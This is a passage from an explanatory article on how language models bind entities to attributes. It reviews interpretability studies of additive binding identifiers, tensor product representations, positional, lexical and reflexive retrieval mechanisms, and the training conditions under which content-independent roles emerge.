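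vector for the country in pair k = f(country) + b(k)

The names have a similar formula with identifier vectors of their own.

To test this, they estimated the difference between identifiers 0 and 1 by averaging over 500 texts. They then added the difference to one pair's vectors and subtracted it from the other's. The table shows how often the answers from LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, still matched the original text.

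| Identifiers swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the identifiers of only the countries or only the names made the model switch Alice's and Bob's cities in its answers. Swapping both restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the direction of the difference matters.

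The identifiers encode more than a token's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the position information of the two names, the answers hardly changed. The identifiers also work across tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, accuracy was 88% with identifiers estimated from the same task, 71% with identifiers from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with identifiers from a task with short biographies. Random vectors gave 31%, about the level of guessing.

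The effect was stronger in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families. On one question-answering task, however, the model instead used what Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

### Are additive identifiers an alternative to tensor products?

An additive code is a special case of a linearly transformed TPR. If we append a 1 to both the content vector f and the identifier b, their tensor product contains f, b and all the products of their entries. A matrix W can keep f and b and discard the products. A TPR will therefore also fit additive identifiers, so a good fit to vectors that each hold one item can't show whether the network multiplies or adds.

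The same edit should have different effects under the two codes. With addition, changing identifier 0 to identifier 1 adds the same vector for every country. With a plain tensor product, the change is f ⊗ (r₁ − r₀), which differs for each country. Feng and Steinhardt used a single averaged difference for all countries and it almost always worked, which favours addition. But an average could also work with tensor products if the country vectors share a large component, so the evidence isn't decisive.

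Addition is enough in these texts because Alice and Bob have separate tokens. If one vector had to hold both people, addition would lose the pairing, as it does for the words and positions of "cats chase dogs". A network that stores several entities in one vector needs something more, such as a separate subspace for each. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey report that language models have such subspaces. They used probes to separate a single token's vector into information about the entity the text is currently describing and information about the previous one. The two kinds of information were in largely orthogonal "slots", much like the fillers of a TPR with orthogonal roles.

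One model could therefore use both additive identifiers and tensor products. Adding an identifier is a simple way to label a token that holds one item, while tensor products suit a vector that has to keep many items separate, such as the one for a sentence's final period. GPT-OSS seems to need tensor products, since McCoy and colleagues had the most success replacing its input vectors with sums of several bindings.

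### Three ways to find the answer

Feng and Steinhardt tested texts with only two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used up to 20 pairs and found that models combine three ways of retrieving the answer.

The researchers use activation patching. In one example, the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Just before the model retrieves the answer, the researchers replace the last token's vector with one from a second text. In that text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers can then infer from the model's answer what the copied vector specified.

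| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism finds the answer using a pointer to it. This is useful because tokens in these models can receive information only from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't contain "tea", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name whose vector includes "tea". An earlier step has to identify Tim as the answer and produce a pointer to that word.

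The model could also answer "pie" if the copied vector already contained that answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which was not in the first text. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it one layer later. At the earlier layer, the vector therefore held a pointer to a word missing from the first text, rather than the word itself.

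The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine models on two of the tasks, and ran two of the models on all ten. With 20 groups of entities, the positional mechanism determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms became more important for these middle groups. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer was the last entity in its group, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when it was the first.

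To see whether these mechanisms are enough to explain the model's choices, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of each group i:

score = w_P N(i; i_P, σ) + w_L [i = i_L] + w_R [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve whose width σ depends on i_P, and each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. For the smallest Gemma model on one task, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 with the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

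Only the positional mechanism fully separates role from content, because "second pair" means the same thing whatever the pair contains. The binding identifiers are similar, since they depend on a pair's order in the list. The lexical mechanism uses one item's content to locate another, and the reflexive mechanism depends on the identity of the answer.

The positional mechanism is also the one that becomes imprecise in long lists. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, it barely distinguished the groups in the first half of the text, except for the very first. A model that relied only on such content-free roles would do badly on long texts.

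These tasks avoid the hardest part of the binding problem. People and foods come from separate lists, so a model never has to determine whether Ann loves or is loved. The results explain how a model finds the right group, but not how it would distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

### When the bindings change

If identifiers work as addresses, a model could handle a change in the story by redirecting an address instead of rewriting the stored items. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found evidence of this in four Gemma and Llama models. In their texts, a rabbit is in box R, a sock in box S and a toy in box T. After an instruction to swap the items in R and S, the model has to answer what box R now contains.

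The models did not seem to build a complete new list of boxes and items after the swap. Information about the answer, "sock", came directly from where the text first mentioned it, and information about the swap had its main effect when the model was about to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

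Oh and Demberg then changed the identifier in the queries of the heads that determine where the model attends. They had estimated this identifier by averaging over many different words, so it contained little information about any particular box or item. In Gemma-2-9B, the change moved the heads' strongest attention to the intended pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. When they also changed the keys to match, the effect nearly disappeared, as expected if the heads compare identifiers.

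The evidence for this comparison is much weaker in the other models. In Gemma-3-12B, changing the query moved the strongest attention in only 4% of cases, compared with 8% for a random change. In the two Llama models, changing the keys had a clear effect, but changing the queries did not.

Content-independent roles also occur in models that process images. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave models images of three coloured squares in a row and replaced the final token's vector with the one from a run on another image. In Qwen2-VL-7B, doing this at layers 20 to 22 made the model name the colour that the original image had at the other image's target position. From layer 23 on, the model named the other image's colour. The vector thus specifies a position before it specifies a colour.

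Most of this position information came from the model's image-processing component, and it was present in background areas as well as in the objects. Cui and colleagues strengthened it in photographs of everyday scenes and corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about where things were.

### What makes content-independent roles arise in training

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out when such roles develop. Each input has an example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a second example of the same pattern. For instance, the network should answer "r" after "p q p r s" and "s" after "p q q r s".

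The third token reveals the pattern, so Li and Webb looked for the roles in its vector. They averaged this vector over 1,000 examples of each pattern, using the same tokens for both, and took the difference between the averages. In new examples, they added or subtracted this difference at every layer and measured how often the network gave the answer for the other pattern (the flip rate). A high flip rate means the network uses a role vector that works for any tokens. The table shows the rates for transformers the size of GPT-2 Small.

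| What varied | Least diverse | Most diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: near 100% |
| Number of patterns | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that had only one role in training | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

With 200 examples, the networks couldn't do the task on new inputs, so the low flip rate is expected. The comparison of 2 and 10 patterns doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number of patterns, because the ten patterns were also longer. The last row is better evidence. Those networks all scored nearly perfectly on inputs like those in training, but they used a general role vector only if many tokens had appeared in both roles.

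Li and Webb also tested known tokens in new roles, as COGS does with "hedgehog". In the most extreme case, every token appeared only as A or only as B in training, and the test reversed these roles. Transformers with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but those with a larger vocabulary did well. A network can therefore learn to use familiar content in a new role, at least in a task this simple.

A second task was closer to Feng and Steinhardt's. The inputs used arbitrary tokens, but an equivalent in words would be "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with the answer "tall". Li and Webb estimated the identifiers for the first and second pairs from half of the entities and tested them on the other half. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. It fell from 100% to 44% when each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute.

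Networks without attention did equally well. A multilayer perceptron had a flip rate of 100% on both tasks, though on the pattern task it needed about twice as much training as the transformer. Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the data, not the architecture, drives the development of these mechanisms.

Their own results suggest that network size matters too. With a vocabulary of 50, a 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it first mastered the pattern task, while a 2-layer one had a rate of 96%. The 12-layer network's rate rose sharply with much more training, so in this case low diversity delayed the general solution but didn't prevent it.

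The flip rate detects only one kind of binding, in which the network adds the same role vector to any content, because it relies on an average over many tokens. In a network that used plain tensor products, the effect of a role would depend on the content, and much of it could cancel out in the average. A network could therefore use a TPR and still have a low flip rate, and a high flip rate doesn't show that the network multiplies role and content vectors.

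A large vocabulary is probably not enough for harder tasks. Smolensky and colleagues trained small transformers on patterns containing hundreds of different symbols, but the models still failed on symbols that had appeared only in copying examples. In Li and Webb's tests, by contrast, every token had filled at least one role in the task itself. Researchers could test whether this explains the difference by training networks on the longer patterns with each symbol restricted to one field, then testing them with those symbols in other fields.
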